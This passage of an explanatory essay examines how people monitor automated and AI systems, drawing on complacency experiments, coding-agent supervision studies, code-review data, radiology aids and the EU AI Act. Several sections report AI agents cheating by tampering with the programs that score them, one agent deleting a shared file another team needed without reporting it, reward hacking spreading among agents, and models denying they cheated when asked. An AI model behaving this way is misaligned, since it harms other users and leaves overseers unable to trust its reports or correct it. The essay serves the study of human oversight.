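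Planting failures should make operators monitor more, because each check is then more likely to find something, but the evidence from earlier experiments is mixed. Students whose aid had missed faults during training later checked more while it was silent. But people in the 1992 reliability experiment whose program failed more often did not catch a larger share of its failures, perhaps because they never learned which ones they had missed. Planted failures will probably help more if operators learn which ones they missed.

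In the earlier example with invented numbers, the automation failed once in 1,000 hours and a miss cost 10,000. The operator's cost-optimal rate was 1.2 looks a minute, well below the three needed to catch 95 percent of failures. Planting one failure an hour, with a penalty of 50 for missing it, would raise his optimal rate to three. The penalty could be this small because planted failures would occur 1,000 times as often as real ones.

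The employer should want these extra looks only if the operator's estimate of the cost of a miss left out enough harm to other people, such as passengers. If 10,000 were the full cost, the extra looks would be wasteful, because they would cost 5.4 an hour and prevent only 2.5 an hour in real losses.

Planted failures also have risks. Operators who see many of them may dismiss a real failure as another test, or learn to spot only the faults that their employer usually plants. They may also act on a planted fault before anyone tells them it is a test. A screener who stops a harmless bag causes a short delay, but a pilot who responds to a false altimeter reading could endanger the aircraft, so that kind of test belongs in a simulator.

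## Applying the definition to people who supervise AI systems

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps with little help. A coding agent, for example, reads files, writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. The user is its operator because they gave it the task and are responsible for the result. A doctor who reads scans with an AI aid is in a similar position.

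The early complacency experiments mostly used gauges, and a person can see in about a second whether a gauge's pointer is in its normal position. Someone reviewing two hundred lines of new code has to work out what the code should do before they can tell whether it does. This makes it less obvious what would count as a single check, a failure or an adequate monitoring rate.

### What counts as a look

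The operator of an agent can approve each action before it happens, read the finished work, or review a sample of the agent's logs afterwards. Which of these checks happens early enough depends on the failure. Reading faulty code tomorrow is as good as reading it today, as long as nobody has released it. If the agent is about to delete the only copy of a database, the operator has to check before the command runs.

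Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask most users for approval before it ran commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of complacency, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent of all commands.

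An experiment in the same article is more informative. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

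That decline looks like complacency setting in, but the testers who got past 50 requests may have been less careful from the start, since each tester met only one dangerous command and people who click through requests quickly probably see more requests. The testers also had no work of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the requests with its own automated check. Still, most testers approved the dangerous command while it was on their screen. Clicking "approve" doesn't show that a person read anything, so it shouldn't count as a look.

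### Checks that could not have found the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded what 36 people did while they supervised a coding agent through six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which the tests did not catch. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

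They fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In all but six tasks they did some checking beyond the required tests, but much of it could not have helped. In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

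The 43 tasks in which the defect survived break down as follows.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, for example by asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

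In 34 of these tasks, nothing the participant did would have revealed the defect. These participants were like a pilot who checks the altimeter every ten seconds when the fault shows only on the mode display. Another five tasks match the cases in which people looked at a gauge without noticing the problem. In the last four, participants failed to respond rather than failed to monitor.

Eye movements did not reliably distinguish the tasks in which people caught the defect from those in which they missed it, but time did. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Those who fixed it also spent a larger share of their time not typing. Counting looks or clicks is therefore a worse way to measure monitoring here than in a cockpit. A researcher has to judge what each check could have revealed, which is possible when the researcher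 planted the defect but much harder in ordinary work.

Participants rarely knew that they had checked too little. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Whether they were complacent depends on the standard used for adequate checking. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes, which is fair for a laboratory exercise, and that he would check more if the stakes were high.

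The experiment also offers evidence on how long a failure keeps people alert, which the 2010 model left open. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the effect of a failure fades quickly, but warn that only six people were in the group with the gap. People who had not yet met a visible failure in that round caught about 39 percent of silent defects, so fading alertness alone should have returned the rate to about that level, not to 9 percent. Chance or harder tasks probably explain part of the drop.

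### What a check costs

In the cockpit, a look takes about a second away from other work. In this experiment, tasks in which people fixed a silent defect took about five minutes longer than tasks in which they missed it, although they spent some of that time on the repair.

Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a piece of code by hand and 50 minutes to check an agent's version properly. The agent saves him ten minutes if he checks everything, and he can save more only by leaving something unchecked. Bagheri and Jamieson raised the same difficulty when they asked whether a gauge task needed automating at all, although the operator in their case at least knew how to read the gauge.

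An agent can also produce work that its operator can't check. Beginners in the experiment fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often people used agents made no detectable difference. A beginner who reads every line but understands only half of them is monitoring often enough. If he misused the agent, he did so earlier, by giving it a job whose result he couldn't judge when he had nobody else to ask.

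### Reviewing more code with the same people

In most software companies, a second programmer reviews a change before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technical chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was counted in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that the company accepts. Output per developer doubled after ten months, and by then about 90 percent of the changes were labeled as AI-written.

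The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19 to 84 percent.

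Because the total number of changes grew, these shares imply that the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number without one roughly quadrupled. The reviewers were apparently doing more than before but not keeping up with the volume.

Trust in AI does not seem to be the main reason. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9 percent more human comments. If reviewers had been approving AI code because they trusted it, they should have reviewed it less than other code. Competition for their time fits these results better, as it did in the 1993 experiments, although the comparison can't rule out that AI-written changes were harder to understand.

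Despite the thinner review, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Many of the missing comments might not have been preventing serious faults, or the automated reviewers might have caught what people no longer did. It might also be too early to tell, since He and colleagues point out that counting reversals misses many defects and code that will be hard to maintain. These reviewers monitored too little by the standard of what reviewers did before AI. Nobody has measured what the unreviewed changes will cost, so it is unknown whether the reviewers also monitored too little by the cost-optimal standard.

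*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in human review elsewhere. Human reviewers left about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, on both AI-written and other code. They reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Review coverage was lowest for people running fleets of agents, at under 30 percent. Only about half of that group's changes had received review even before agentic tools came into use, so the agents can't account for all of the difference.

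Both studies count reviews and comments but don't measure how much reviewers read. A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have studied it for an hour. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the people who caught defects spent more of their time not typing than those who didn't, which is a reason to be careful about treating a lack of comments as neglect.

### A change the user may not see

An AI agent's performance can change in several ways. The agent can make an isolated error, or it can start on a new kind of task, such as payroll after a good record on web pages. The company that supplies it can also replace the underlying model without changing the interface. Users may not keep track of these replacements, and the usage logs that He and colleagues analyzed did not record which model a developer was using.

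Models can differ greatly in ways that a user would not notice from their finished work. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores them instead of doing the job. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the shares ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

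A user who switched from the best of these models to the worst would see cheating rise from about one run in 125 to five in eight. The table shows how this changes the value of checking. It uses invented figures for the other inputs: checking a run costs $20 and catches 80 percent of cheats, and each cheat the user misses costs $500.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected loss that one check prevents | Runs to check for a 95% chance of catching at least one cheat |
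|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $3.20 | 467 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | $16.40 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | $32.00 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | $74.40 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | $251.20 | 5 |

Checking is worthwhile only when more than 5 percent of runs involve cheating, so the best policy is to check every run above that rate and none below it. A user who sensibly stopped checking GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore be badly complacent if he did the same with Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though his behavior had not changed.

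The required rate, by contrast, is the same for every model. To catch 95 percent of cheats, the user would have to read at least 95 percent of the runs, however rare the cheats are. If the user catches only 80 percent of the cheats in the runs they read, even reading every run would not reach that target.

Published cheating rates are a rough guide to which side of the 5 percent threshold a user is on. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which includes the threshold, and Gray Swan's scenarios are not a sample of any particular user's work. Checking a few runs at random can help, even when each check is not worthwhile on its own, because it shows whether the rate has changed. Five checks would probably expose a switch to the worst model in the table, but a switch to Gemini 4 Neon could easily go unnoticed for dozens of checks, even though that model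 cheats ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra.

The rate of cheating can also change while the model stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A supervisor who tests one agent alone, finds it honest and bases monitoring on that result may therefore check a team of the same agents far too little.

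Asking the agent what it did takes less effort than reading its logs, but the user learns less. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

### Doctors reading scans with AI

Radiologists can usually do the aid's whole task themselves from the same image, so researchers can compare their readings with and without it. But the number of diseases they find does not show how closely they looked. Suppose six of 1,000 scans show a cancer, and an aid marks 40 scans, including five of the six. A radiologist who studies only the marked scans can find five cancers. A colleague who reads all 1,000 without the aid might also find five, missing a different one. The two would score the same in a trial that counted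 only cancers found, even though the first radiologist ignored 960 scans.

To tell them apart, a researcher would have to record how long each radiologist spent on unmarked scans or how often each one found cancers the aid had missed. Better overall results with an aid are a good reason to use it, but radiologists could get those results even while monitoring less.

Reading the other 960 scans at a minute each would take 16 hours and might find one more cancer. A hospital can fairly call the radiologist who skips those scans complacent if it thinks the extra reading is worth paying for, but otherwise it should stop asking him to sign for them.

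### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems the law classes as high-risk to enable the people overseeing those systems to monitor them and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Suppliers must also enable overseers to stay aware of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which the article calls automation bias.

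The article sets no monitoring rate and requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", so it doesn't specify how much checking is enough. It relies on awareness to address overreliance, but teaching people about automation bias had only limited success in the earlier experiments. The duty to make monitoring possible may matter more, if it leads suppliers to make failures easier to see.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, such as certain police and border uses, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately verified it. Separate verification is important because students who worked in pairs made as many errors as those who worked alone.

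None of these duties applied in December 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Annex III includes AI in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, while medical devices are among the products with the later date, according to the National Law Review. The duties will therefore apply to banks using AI to assess loans before they apply to hospitals using AI built into a scanner. An agent that writes ordinary business software would probably fall into neither group.

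### Fewer checks, in better places

Human review arguably becomes weaker as AI systems improve. Their errors become rarer, so each check finds less. Automatic tests remove the obvious errors, and those that remain look like correct work. The systems also produce more work, but reviewers have no more hours to check it. Article 14 could then leave a company with a reviewer who approves everything and catches very little, as most of the 1,053 testers did.

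The opposite argument is that constant checking was the mistake. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3 percent of requests to run a command but 39 percent of plans for a whole task. Some of the rejected plans are surely matters of taste, since a plan gives people more to disagree with. But a person who reads one plan and objects to it has probably supervised more than one who clicks "approve" 50 times.

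The company now uses an automated check for dangerous commands by default. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands in the experiment, or 89 percent, and the testers refused only six that it would have let through. Requiring approval from both the check and the testers would have blocked just under 90 percent. The published comparison does not include how many harmless commands the check would have blocked, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This kind of check also does not catch code that is safe to run but wrong, like the program that ignored refunds.

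Many users had already changed how they supervise. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, writes that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. A summary of the study by jc-aiwiki puts the figure above 40 percent for experienced users, who also interrupted the agent more often (about 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for new users). Experienced users may have been monitoring the agent instead of approving each action. They may also have been giving it harder work, which goes wrong more often. The figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because nobody counted how often users should have interrupted but didn't.

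Some proposals for better-placed checks rely on the older experiments, not new measurements. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) cite Parasuraman and his co-authors for the claim that complacency grows with workload, and design a system for submarine crews around it. The system would estimate how busy the crew is from data such as depth and the number of nearby vessels, and show them fewer low-value security alerts when they are busy. It would also pick some cases at random for a person to review. Conklin and colleagues did not test the system on a crew, and they call their central claim a hypothesis.

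They acknowledge the main risk of their proposal. If a system handles more cases by itself whenever its supervisors are busy, they may learn to accept whatever it decides, and they would be least able to notice a fault when it showed them the least. Random reviews would help only if the reviewer knew what evidence would show that a decision was wrong.
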